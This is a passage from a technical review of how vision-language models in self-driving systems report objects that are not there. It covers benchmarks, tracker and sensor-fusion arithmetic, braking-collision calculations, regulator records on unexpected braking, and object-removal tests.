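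Part of this gain may be unrelated to language priors. In the comparison, the unmodified model sampled its answers according to their probabilities, so it sometimes gave a less likely one. Setting α to 1 doubles the scores that include the picture, which makes the model choose the likelier answer more often even if the text-only scores are the same for every token.

A text-only comparison cannot show whether the cars in a particular picture make a false "yes" more likely. The question "Is there a traffic light in the image?" does not mention cars or pedestrians, so without the picture, the model gives the same probabilities for a crowded junction and an empty field. Any link between the cars and a false "yes" must therefore depend on the image features.

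In a long description, the object names a decoder has already written can also prompt it to name associated objects. Ren and colleagues give an example in which a model describing a picture of a taxi added a suitcase and a truck that were not there, but they did not test whether the taxi caused the error.

### Choosing absent objects by association

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a test called HalluScope that chooses absent objects by their association with the objects in the picture. It uses COCO photographs, not road scenes. For each absent object c, the test adds up its PMI with every object s in the picture, counting only positive values:

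score(c) = Σₛ max(PMI(c, s), 0)

The next question in the test is about the absent object with the highest score. One photograph of a baseball game contained a bat, a belt, a chair, sunglasses and a person. The associated object was a baseball cap, and the random object was a statue. Another question assumed that the cap was there: "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

The table shows how often four models were right about absent objects, averaged over two sets of 3,000 pictures. In the last column, an answer counted as right if it did not treat the object as present.

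| Model | Random object | Associated object | Associated object, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89.2% | 58.5% | 5.9% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 81.1% | 60.4% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.6% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.2% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

All four models did worse on associated objects than on random ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, falsely reported about 5% of the random objects and 19% of the associated ones. A fifth model, InternVL3.5-8B, was correct on 69% of absent associated objects, compared with an average of 95% on present objects and absent random ones.

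Qwen2-VL-7B's score is probably too high. When a detector was unsure whether an object was present, Khayatan and colleagues used Qwen2-VL-7B to decide. Any object it wrongly judged to be present could not be used as an "absent" object, so the test left out some cases in which the model would have made a false report. This may be why it scored higher than its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on associated objects.

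Like POPE, HalluScope changes the question but not the picture, so it does not isolate association as the cause. A baseball picture is more likely to contain an overlooked cap than an overlooked statue, and a batting helmet looks more like a cap than a statue.

The evidence on presupposition is stronger, because the picture and the absent object stay the same and only the question changes. False reports by Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 15% to 42% when the question presupposed the object. When Khayatan and colleagues asked what colour the bus was in a picture with no bus, for example, the model answered that it was white. Labelling errors would affect both questions equally, so they would not explain the increase. The question itself must have caused most of it, although the answer format also changed, from yes-or-no to open.

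Training can reduce errors caused by presupposition without reducing those caused by association. Khayatan and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on pairs of answers, rewarding the one that matched the picture over the one that described something absent. Its accuracy on presupposed objects rose from 58.0% to 82.8%, while its accuracy on associated objects stayed at about 85%. A model that has learned to reject a misleading question may still be just as likely as before to answer "yes" when asked directly about an object that often appears with those in the picture.

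LLaVA-1.5-7B improved on both kinds of question after similar training. But the share of present objects it recognised fell from 94.9% to 84.3%, so some of the improvement came from a greater tendency to answer "no". The newer Qwen3-VL rejected 81.6% of the presupposed objects without this training. Khayatan and colleagues did not report its accuracy on associated objects.

### Conditional frequency in indoor scenes

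*Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared false reports directly with conditional frequency. The study tested 3D-LLM and LL3DA, which take a cloud of measured 3D points as input instead of a photograph. The scenes came from ScanNet, a dataset of indoor spaces such as bedrooms, bathrooms and offices.

For each kind of object, researchers calculated the share of test scenes without it in which a model falsely reported it. They then ranked the objects from the highest rate to the lowest and plotted how often each appears when another object is present. This frequency tended to fall along the ranking, so the models tended to falsely report objects more often if those objects usually accompany others.

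This correlation is weak evidence that association causes the false reports. Floors appear in 1,506 of the 1,513 scenes, so a floor is almost certain to be present whatever else is in the room. Its PMI with other objects must therefore be almost zero, like that of cars in BDD100K. False reports also rose with how often an object appears, and frequency alone could explain the whole trend. Because only seven scenes have no floor, the false-report rate for floors is based on at most seven cases. Plotting false reports against PMI would better separate the effect of association from that of frequency.

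### A traffic light that was not there

*Hallucination Elimination and Semantic Enhancement Framework for Vision-Language Models in Traffic Scenarios* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest published example from a road. A VLM described a street as an intersection with a traffic light and a person standing next to a motorcycle, none of which was in the picture. The model then advised the car to wait for the light to turn green, which could have left it waiting indefinitely. It also failed to mention a traffic cone in the left lane.

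Association could have caused this error through the encoder, which may have produced features typical of an intersection, or through the decoder, which may have written "intersection" first and then added the traffic light that usually goes with it. Fan and colleagues discuss limited training data, weak encoders, poor projectors and language priors as general causes of such errors, but did not test which one was responsible here.

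Their correction method, HCOENet, checks each object outside the description in which it appeared:

1. A language model extracts the names of the objects from each sentence.
2. Two VLMs, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, each answer whether the object is in the picture. If they disagree, a larger version of InstructBLIP decides.
3. The language model rewrites the sentence without the objects that failed the check.
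4. An image tagger and a detector search the picture for important objects that the description left out, such as the traffic cone.

Asking about the traffic light separately should remove the influence of the word "intersection" earlier in the description. On POPE, the method raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 12.58% for Mini-InternVL-4B and 4.28% for mPLUG-Owl3. But POPE consists of general photographs, and the checking models may have learned the same associations as the model they check. Judging by Ren and colleagues' scores, a smaller version of InstructBLIP wrongly answered "yes" to about 27% of POPE questions about absent objects that often appear in COCO pictures with the objects shown. The first two checkers also use the same language model, FlanT5-XXL, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models.

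*RoadscapesQA* (Iyer, Rathinagiriswaran and Jyothikamalesh S, 2026) tested four models on pictures from roads in southern India. The questions asked how many objects of some kind a picture contained, whether a kind was present, and whether there were more of one kind than another. An answer counted as a hallucination if it gave too high a number or a false "yes". The hallucination rate was 21.8% for GPT-4o, 15.4% for GPT-4o-mini, 14.6% for PaliGemma and 13.7% for Phi-3.5.

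These rates do not measure how often a model reports an object that is absent, because they combine different mistakes, such as counting five cars where there are four and reporting a car on an empty road. Iyer and colleagues did not publish separate figures. GPT-4o may also have counted real objects that were missing from the labels. The study did not compare pictures with and without the objects that usually appear alongside a given object, so it provides no evidence about whether learned associations caused the errors.

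### Answers without visual evidence

A model can also answer a driving question correctly without using the picture. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 VLMs in 17 settings with the DriveBench benchmark. One setting used clear pictures, 15 used pictures damaged by effects such as fog, motion blur or a failed camera, and the last used completely black pictures, so only the text was informative.

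The table shows the accuracy of seven models on multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Model | Clear pictures | Black pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

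Four of the seven models did about as well without the picture as with it. The questions included the camera and the object's position in the image. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models guessed from these details and from what vehicles usually do. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going ahead" for every type of damage, whatever the picture showed.

This behaviour can be hard to detect when many questions have the same correct answer. In DriveLM, the source of DriveBench's questions, "Going Straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own future movement, so a model could score above 70% by always choosing it. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but several models still did much better than chance when shown black pictures.

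DriveBench shows that many of these models have strong language priors about driving. It does not show how often those priors override a clear picture, because a model may rely on them only when it has no picture. The multiple-choice questions also concern the movement of objects that exist, so the test does not isolate association as a cause of false reports. Asking "Is there a traffic light?" with a black picture would measure the prior for a light directly.

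The wording of the question also affected whether models admitted that they could not see. When Xie and colleagues mentioned in the question that the picture was dark, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points. Several models declined more often to judge the object's movement when the question named the damage to the picture; otherwise, they usually gave an answer.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) introduced a test called DriveAnswer. Each question comes in two versions, one with enough visual evidence to answer it and one without, for which the correct response is to decline to answer. For example, the second version may leave out the earlier frames that show whether a car is moving.

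| Model | Answered without enough evidence |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.9% |
| Molmo2-ER | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.6% |

Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of questions about movement correctly when it had the evidence, which is all an ordinary accuracy score would have measured. But it both answered correctly with the evidence and declined to answer without it on only about 1% of these questions.

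Training largely removed the problem on this test. After Nguyen and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B on matched examples, both models answered without enough evidence less than 2% of the time. Their accuracy on answerable questions also rose, so they had not simply learned to refuse.

In the version of DriveAnswer with too little evidence, the objects are often still visible. The test therefore measures whether a model answers too readily, not whether it reports absent objects, and it does not isolate the effect of learned associations. A model that has learned to decline when earlier frames are missing might still report a traffic light at a crossing that has none, because its input would be complete and it would have no obvious reason to decline.

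### Telling the model what is present

One way to reduce false reports is to give the VLM a list of the objects in the scene. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B the objects from the nuScenes labels and told it that nothing else existed. The paper reports the model's overall accuracy on driving questions, but not its rate of false reports.

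This uses the question to rule objects out instead of presupposing them, but the model then depends on the list. A car on the road has no human-made labels, so the list would have to come from its own detector. If the detector mistook a patch of wall for a traffic light, the prompt would present the light as real. Leaving objects off the list is also dangerous. The nuScenes object classes do not include traffic lights, so a list based on them would tell the model that a real red light did not exist.

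### Small models and streets without pedestrians

In October 2025, Theodoridis and colleagues published results that at first seem to contradict the evidence of frequent false reports. They tested nine VLMs with fewer than 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a car's computer. Their test set included 180 pictures of simulated roads with no pedestrians and 200 real pictures from nuScenes with no labelled people. When asked whether any pedestrians were crossing the simulated roads, none of the models falsely reported one. On the nuScenes pictures, the models wrongly reported people in 0% to 4.5% of cases.

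These rates are low partly because some models tended to answer "no". Qwen2.5-VL-3B made no false reports on either set, but it answered "no" to almost every question about whether pedestrians were present, even when they were. Its overall accuracy on simulated roads was 17.3%. Other models also tended to answer "no" when pedestrians were far away. A low rate of false reports therefore means little unless the model also finds most of the pedestrians who are present.

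Unlabelled people may also have made the real pictures look easier than they were. Three of the 23 human participants reported people in pictures labelled as having none. Theodoridis and colleagues attribute this mostly to distant pedestrians whom the nuScenes annotators had left out. If a model missed those pedestrians and answered "no", its answer would have counted as correct.

The low rates also depended on the wording of the question. When Theodoridis and colleagues changed the question for the real pictures from "Are there any people in the image?" to "Do you see any humans present in the image?", false reports by InternVL2.5-2B-MPO rose from 4.5% to 47.5% on the same pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave a number above zero for 9% of the pictures without people when asked how many people were in the image, and for 52% of the same pictures when asked how many it could *count*. The rates for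 most other models changed much less.

None of this rules out false reports caused by association. The simulated roads were otherwise empty, so they lacked the parked cars and other objects that might suggest a pedestrian. The real streets were more cluttered, but Theodoridis and colleagues did not compare pictures containing many of the objects that usually appear near pedestrians with pictures containing few.

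The benchmark does not test for absent traffic lights either. Every picture used for its question about the light's colour contains a light, and the possible answers are red, yellow and green. The models chose the right colour 73% to 82% of the time. Adding pictures of streets with cars and pedestrians but no traffic light, along with "none" as a possible answer, would show how often the models name a colour for a light that is not there. Asking the same models "Is there a traffic light?" about the same pictures would show how many of those errors came from the colour question presupposing a light.

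## What a false report does to a vehicle

A false report matters once it changes how the car moves. In a modular system, before the car responds, a tracker links detections over time, the software compares them with data from other sensors and a map, and the planner chooses a path around the objects that remain. Each step can remove a false pedestrian or traffic light, but errors caused by learned associations are harder to remove than random ones.

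### Tracking over several frames

A single false box rarely makes a car brake, because the tracker must detect an object in more than one frame. The tracker predicts where each object it follows will be in the next frame and checks for a new box nearby. A box that matches no existing object starts a tentative track. The tracker passes the object to the planner only after several matches, such as three in a row, and deletes the track after several frames without a match.

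Requiring a detection to appear in several consecutive frames works well against random errors. Suppose a detector draws a false pedestrian at some spot in 10% of frames, and the errors are independent from frame to frame. The chance of a false box in three given consecutive frames is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

A false detection caused by context will probably recur in the next frame, because the same wall, parked cars and people stay in view as the car approaches a crossing. As an invented example, suppose a detector makes such an error in 10% of frames. If the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the error recurs in 90% of the frames that come after a frame with it, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1%. That is 81 times as high, although the detector makes the error in the same share of frames. Any error with a lasting cause is more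 likely to repeat in this way, including mistaking a wall lamp for a traffic light.

Requiring more matches would remove more false objects, but it would also delay the response to real ones. At 10 frames per second, three frames take 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres. The tracker also delays deletion. If it keeps an object for five frames without a match, a false pedestrian stays on the planner's list for half a second after the detector stops reporting it.

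### Comparison with lidar, radar and the map

Lidar can often rule out a false pedestrian. It sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, so a person standing 20 metres ahead on an open road should reflect some pulses from that distance. If the pulses instead come back from the road and buildings beyond, the space is empty. The check is weaker at long range, where few pulses would hit a person. It fails if the camera has mistaken a real post for a pedestrian, because the post also reflects the pulses.

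Lidar cannot confirm the colour of a traffic light. It measures distance and how strongly a surface reflects its own laser, usually at a single infrared wavelength, so it may detect the light's housing but not which lamp is lit. Radar, which measures distance and speed, has the same limitation. A map can show where the lights are, and IARA used this to discard detections in other places, but a map cannot show their current colour. Unless the junction transmits the state of its signals by radio, the vehicle has to rely on cameras for the colour. A second camera is a weak check if the same model processes both images, because the model may make the same mistake on each.

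Evidence from another sensor can rule out a falsely detected object only if the software uses it. Requiring both camera and lidar to detect a pedestrian before the car brakes would reduce false reports, but the system would miss any pedestrian that either sensor missed. Because such a miss can be fatal, a developer may prefer to let the car brake on the camera's evidence alone.

In an older experiment, security researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car slowed to 14 mph (23 km/h), even though the figure was flat and the car had forward radar and ultrasonic sensors. They also hid a stop sign in an advertisement on a roadside television screen. The sign appeared for half a second, and another Model X stopped in the middle of the road. In a separate test, the car detected every projected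 road sign shown for longer than 416 milliseconds.

These experiments show that a false object can make a production car brake, even if the car has several kinds of sensor, but they are not evidence of learned association. The researchers blamed training pictures that contained no projections, so that a flat image with the right outline and colours was enough to cause a detection. More use of context might have helped here, because a person lying flat on the asphalt or standing inside an advertisement is out of place.

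### How the harm depends on the object

How hard a car brakes for a false object depends on its speed and on how far away the object appears to be. To stop from speed v within distance d, the car needs a constant deceleration of

a = v² ÷ (2d)

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) has to brake at 2.4 m/s² to stop for a false pedestrian 40 metres ahead, which is firm but ordinary braking. If the false pedestrian first appears 16 metres ahead, the vehicle has to brake at 6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. The same detection error can therefore be a nuisance or a danger, depending on when it passes the tracker.

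The likely response also depends on what the system reports.

| False report | Likely response | Main danger | What could rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the road | Hard braking or a swerve | Collision from behind or with traffic alongside | Lidar showing empty road |
| Car in the lane ahead | Braking or a lane change | Collision from behind or with traffic alongside | Lidar or radar showing an empty lane |
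| Red light | A stop at a green light, or where there is no light | Collision from behind, blocked traffic | A map, but only if there is no light |
| Green light | Driving on without giving way | Collision with crossing traffic or pedestrians | A map, but only if there is no light |

Mislabeled surfaces can have similar effects. If a segmentation model labels part of the road as sidewalk, the planner has less room to route the vehicle.

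A false green light is the most dangerous of the four because it removes a reason to stop. The others generally make the car too cautious, and the danger then comes mainly from the vehicles around it. At an unsignalled crossing, a false green could cause the planner to give the car priority over people about to step into the road. If the car detects a real red light as green, it could drive into crossing traffic.

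Learned associations could cause a model to misreport a light's colour as well as its presence. People often cross in front of a car while its light is red, and cars in the next lane usually start moving when it turns green. A model could learn to infer the colour from these movements, usually correctly. It could then report a green light as red when someone crosses against the signal, or a red light as green when the next lane moves off first on its own arrow. No published experiment on camera images seems to have tested this.

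The nearest evidence comes from a simulation in which a learned association affected the car's decisions, not its vision. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained a driving agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. During training on the "Crossing" task, pedestrians crossed only when the traffic light was green. When they crossed on red in the test, the agent's reward fell from 1.00 to 0.81.

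The agent received a short list of numbers describing the scene, so it had no images to misread. A planner can therefore learn a harmful link between pedestrians and lights even if every detection is correct, and fixing the detector would not remove that link. The reward does not show whether the agent hit pedestrians or stopped for no reason.

Ding and colleagues also tested a method for breaking such links. During training, they replaced one number in a scene's description with the corresponding value from another scene that differed greatly in that number but little in the rest. A learned model then predicted what would happen next. An agent trained this way scored 1.04 when pedestrians crossed on red and 0.96 under the original rule. The method worked on short lists of numbers, and they left extending it to images for future research.

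### A rear-end collision

Braking for a false detection risks a collision from behind. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h, one second apart, which leaves a gap of 13.9 metres. The first car brakes at 6 m/s² for a pedestrian who isn't there. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard.

1. For 1.5 seconds, only the first car brakes. It loses 6 × 1.5 = 9 m/s, and the gap shrinks by ½ × 6 × 1.5² = 6.8 metres, to 7.1 metres.
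2. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the second car remains 9 m/s faster. It closes the remaining 7.1 metres in 0.8 seconds.
3. The cars collide 2.3 seconds after the first one started to brake. The first car has almost stopped, and the second hits it at about 9 m/s (33 km/h).

The second driver was following too closely, but there would have been no collision without the false report.

How long the first car brakes matters as much as how hard. If the second driver copies the first car's braking after a delay, the gap shrinks by the delay multiplied by the speed that the first car loses. A full stop from 50 km/h shrinks the gap by 1.5 × 13.9 = 20.8 metres, about 7 metres more than the cars have between them. But if the false pedestrian disappears from the planner's list and the first car stops braking within 1.5 seconds, it loses at most 9 m/s. The gap then shrinks by no more than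 13.5 metres, and the cars narrowly avoid a collision.

A false report that flickers for a few frames would therefore do no damage here, but one that lasts for the whole approach would cause a crash. Errors caused by context tend to last as long as the context does, which is a second reason to worry about them.

### False vehicles at a simulated junction

This calculation assumes that a false report leads to braking, but in traffic a planner may respond in less obvious ways. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a framework first released in October 2025. The framework inserts errors into the information that a car's control software receives about other vehicles, so an engineer can study the effect of an error without reproducing its cause.

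The simulated car had to cross a one-way street without traffic signals. Five vehicles on that street had priority and reached up to 54 km/h. The control software predicted the gaps between them and adjusted the car's speed so that it would arrive during a gap. The car made 8,695 runs without inserted errors and 9,661 with the framework switched on. Both sets included ordinary sensor error.

The table compares the odds of a collision with the odds in runs without inserted errors.

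| Inserted error | Odds of a collision, relative to no inserted error |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle missing | 5.20 |
| A blind region | 4.92 |
| Positions rotated | 2.52 |
| A false vehicle | 2.23 |
| Information delayed | 1.81 |
| Distances wrong | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Collisions were rare overall. The published statistics imply rates of about 1.3% in runs without inserted errors, 2.8% in runs with false vehicles and 6.3% in runs with missing vehicles. Missing vehicles were more dangerous in this setting, but false vehicles still roughly doubled the risk. A false vehicle can presumably cause a collision with a real one by making the software reject a safe gap or change its timing.

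The figures probably understate the effect of each false vehicle. In half of the conditions, the framework decided once, at the start of the run, whether to insert the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, about 82% of those runs should have contained no error, but they still counted towards the error's odds. In the other conditions, the framework decided again at random in every cycle of about 15 milliseconds.

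Nascimento and colleagues also report that false vehicles reduced the average minimum distance to other traffic by 1.60 metres, from 8.62 metres. This result is hard to accept. For errors of all types that lasted a whole run, the average reduction was 1.73 metres. If the 82% of runs without an error were like the baseline, the average reduction in the other 18% would have to be about 9.5 metres, which is more than the original distance. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs.

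The collision results are more believable because the risk depended on how often the framework inserted errors. When the probability of an error was 1% or 5%, the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline, but at 50% they were 8.53 times as high. Errors that lasted a whole run also raised the odds more than intermittent ones (3.86 times versus 2.34), even though most runs in the whole-run group had no error.

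The experiment used one junction and a simple controller, with no pedestrians or traffic lights. It measured collisions but not how often the car waited forever for a gap, which Nascimento and colleagues leave to future work. Detecting vehicles that are not there would likely cause such waits. The researchers inserted the false vehicles themselves, so the results cover the effects of false reports but not whether learned associations cause them.

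### False objects in a model's reasoning

A vision-language-action model may not keep a list of objects to which a false car could be added. But some of these models write a short text about the scene, called a chain of thought, before choosing a path. If that text mentions a pedestrian who isn't there, does the car brake?

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on three models in the driving simulator CARLA. ORION was trained on data generated in CARLA, while Alpamayo R1 and its successor, Alpamayo v1.5, were trained on real driving.

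The first test measured how often the models' texts contained invented content. Each simulated scene contained one important object or sign and no other traffic. Three language models checked each text and decided by majority vote, and their verdicts agreed closely with a person's on 200 samples. The table shows the share of texts with invented content. Each range covers three distances from the object: over 20 metres, 10 to 20 metres, and under 10 metres.

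| Scene | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | 50–72% | 19–21% | 17–19% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 32–55% | 2–3% | 2–4% |
| Stopped car in the car's lane | 0–31% | 0% | 0% |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 2–39% | 0–40% | 1–22% |
| Red light | 2–14% | 6–18% | 4–11% |
| Green light | 7–22% | 4–18% | 2–15% |
| Stop sign | 0–27% | 0–1% | 1% |

Some of these false reports are about objects that were present. When there was a stopped car in the next lane, the Alpamayo models mostly invented actions for it, such as overtaking. ORION mainly invented vehicles. It also mentioned a car 30 metres straight ahead so regularly that Nguyen and colleagues excluded that error from the count, which means ORION's true rates are higher than the table shows.

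ORION reported things that weren't there far more often near pedestrians than near red lights. It may have learned to associate pedestrians with cars, but the pedestrians and the lights were on different simulated roads, so the road itself could also explain the difference. The right comparison would be the benchmark's empty version of the road used for the pedestrian scenes, but the table of false reports has no figures for it. The low rates with a stopped car ahead don't separate the two explanations either, because "car ahead" is correct in those scenes.

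The models also got the colour of traffic lights wrong. When ORION's output mentioned a light that was red and less than 10 metres away, the colour it gave was correct only 54% of the time, and most of the errors were green. Alpamayo R1 was correct 72% of the time and Alpamayo v1.5 87%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the model's text affected its driving by changing the text and keeping the camera images and other inputs the same. The road was empty, with buildings and a green traffic light. They replaced the text with an instruction to stop for a pedestrian blocking the lane, and separately with one to stop for a stationary car. As a control, they passed the model's own text through the same procedure, and the model's predicted path did not change.

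The table shows how much less distance Alpamayo v1.5 covered with each false text than without it, averaged over seven runs.

| Time | False pedestrian | False car |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1.6 m | 2.1 m |
| 4 seconds | 7.7 m | 10.2 m |
| 5.9 seconds | 14.9 m | 20.1 m |

At 5.9 seconds, the 95% confidence interval was 7.9 to 21.9 metres for the false pedestrian and 17.1 to 23.0 metres for the false car. The top speed in the simulation was 8.5 m/s, so a vehicle following two seconds behind would have been at most 17 metres away. If its driver had not responded, the false detection of a car would have closed that gap.

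False reports in a model's own reasoning can also immobilise a car. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo v1.5 described nonexistent speed bumps and animals in its reasoning and got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced that text with a statement that the road was clear, the model finished the route every time.

The reverse error, missing a real pedestrian, was more dangerous. The researchers placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text stating that the road was clear. Alpamayo v1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian stood in the centre of the lane. It always stopped when it generated its own text. It also stopped for a car blocking the lane regardless of the text, so a large, obvious obstacle could outweigh a false statement.

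ORION, by contrast, drove faster when its text mentioned a pedestrian, an animal or a red light, averaging about 8.2 m/s compared with 6.5 m/s normally. Shuffling the words of a text that made it brake hardly changed the effect, and filling each answer with 150 repetitions of "depicts" slowed it to 3.5 m/s. The text influenced the path, but not through its meaning, so an engineer who found a false pedestrian in ORION's text could not conclude that this was why the car had braked.

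Alpamayo R1 was less sensitive to the text than its successor, v1.5. In a test that measured only the predicted path, a false pedestrian shortened the distance travelled over the next two seconds by 0.04 metres for R1 and 0.35 metres for v1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to v1.5's extra training, which rewarded it for acting in line with its text. The two models also differ in their underlying vision-language model and amount of training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training. If the explanation is right, making a model's driving match its reasoning more closely also makes errors in that reasoning more dangerous.

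The distances for Alpamayo are probably larger than they would be on real roads. Both versions were trained on real driving but tested on simulated images, which may have made them rely less on the camera and more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues describe the effect sizes as upper bounds. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of learned associations, because a researcher wrote the false sentences.

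### Braking on public roads

Public records contain many reports of cars that braked for no apparent reason, but little information about the cause. The largest official file concerns Tesla, whose driver-assistance system requires a human to supervise it. In February 2022, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the investigation covered an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars.

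NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026. By then, it covered 695,000 cars and 1,182 complaints to the agency, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The manufacturer had supplied 25,731 incident reports. The file lists no crashes or injuries. This fits the calculation above, in which brief braking leaves the driver behind enough room. A supervising driver can also cut the braking short with the accelerator.

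The file describes the problem as unexpected brake activation that may cause rapid deceleration. A false report of a pedestrian could produce this symptom, but so could a faulty sensor, an error in predicting another car's path or a fault in the braking system. The number of complaints therefore doesn't show how many false reports occurred.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist or cyclist, and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles. It said the software "may have reacted over-cautiously" in some circumstances and "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision" in others.

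According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), Zoox's cars might brake hard, for example, when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) adds that the problem with cyclists arose when the car's traffic light had just turned green.

The cyclist and the traffic light were really there, and the documents describe a mistaken forecast or an excessive response, not a report of an absent object. A model might learn to associate cyclists, crosswalks and traffic lights, but it is unclear from the documents whether the forecast came from patterns in training data or from a rule that an engineer wrote. Zoox had updated all the affected vehicles by 7 November 2024, and NHTSA closed its investigation in March 2025 after reviewing data that showed the problem had been resolved.

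In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch published a review of injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency for workplace safety. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026), which summarizes that review, reports that test drivers for Waymo and Zoox suffered at least 24 injuries from sudden braking or swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains.

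Some cases of hard braking in robotaxis may involve false reports. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) describes a Waymo test driver in Phoenix who missed more than 150 days of work after the vehicle braked without explanation. In at least two other cases, a Waymo vehicle braked hard for no clear reason. Zoox drivers described repeated hard braking, sometimes for debris that did not exist, and Richman reports that Zoox vehicles were still braking too hard in July 2026.

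Other injuries had different causes. One Waymo vehicle braked so sharply for real children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. Zoox vehicles sometimes stopped abruptly because an internal fault had shut down the whole driving system. Hard braking feels much the same to the person in the seat, whatever the cause. Zoox responded that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles driven.

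These injuries show that false braking can hurt the people inside the car even without a collision. The records cover only injured employees, so they do not show how often this happens. The reported debris also does not point to an association between cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, since a shadow, a plastic bag or a stray lidar reflection could explain it.

No public investigation appears to have named learned co-occurrence as the cause of a braking event. This is weak evidence that it has never caused one, because complaint counts, recall notices and injury records would not reveal it. An investigator would need the recorded sensor data and the software version running at the time to test for it.

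## Testing a model by removing one object from the picture

In an object-removal test, an engineer erases one object from a camera picture and measures how the model's output for a different object changes. The test checks for a learned association between the two objects and requires access to the pictures and the model.

### The test at a junction

1. Choose a labelled object in a photograph, such as a car.
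2. Mark its pixels. This *mask* should extend slightly beyond the object, so that no outline remains.
3. Fill the gap with plausible background, using a program called an *inpainter*.
4. Run the model on the original and the edited picture with the same settings.
5. Compare the outputs for the other objects.

Suppose a photograph of a junction shows one car, one pedestrian and one traffic light. The table gives invented scores for "traffic light" from two image classifiers.

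| Picture | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without the car | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Without the pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Without the light | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Without the light, car or pedestrian | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Both models give the original picture the same score, so an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish them. Model A's score depends almost entirely on the light. Model B's score depends more on the car than on the light, since erasing the car lowers it by 0.35 and erasing the light lowers it by only 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, model B still reports the light after it has been erased.

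The last row helps explain that false report. The patch where the light was is the same in the last two pictures, so a flaw in that patch cannot explain the fall from 0.65 to 0.10. Unless the extra editing itself lowered the score, the car and the pedestrian caused the false report.

Real junctions usually have several traffic lights, and the tester has to erase all of them, or "traffic light" is still the right answer. On a street with 20 cars, erasing one may not change the model's score for "traffic light", because the other 19 are enough to keep it high. It therefore makes sense to erase the cars one at a time, then all together, and then along with the pedestrians.

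For a detector, the natural score is the highest confidence it gives any traffic-light box, including boxes below the reporting threshold. For a segmentation model, the tester compares the predicted labels of pixels outside the mask before and after removing the object.

### The founding study

Shetty and colleagues turned object removal into a set of measurements in 2018. They worked with general photographs, some of which show streets.

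They first tested an image classifier on the 80 classes of COCO. Let S_c be the classifier's score for class *c*, and let I − k be picture I with object *k* erased. For every other object *k* in the picture, a classifier that is robust to context should satisfy

S_c(I − k) ≥ S_c(I − c)

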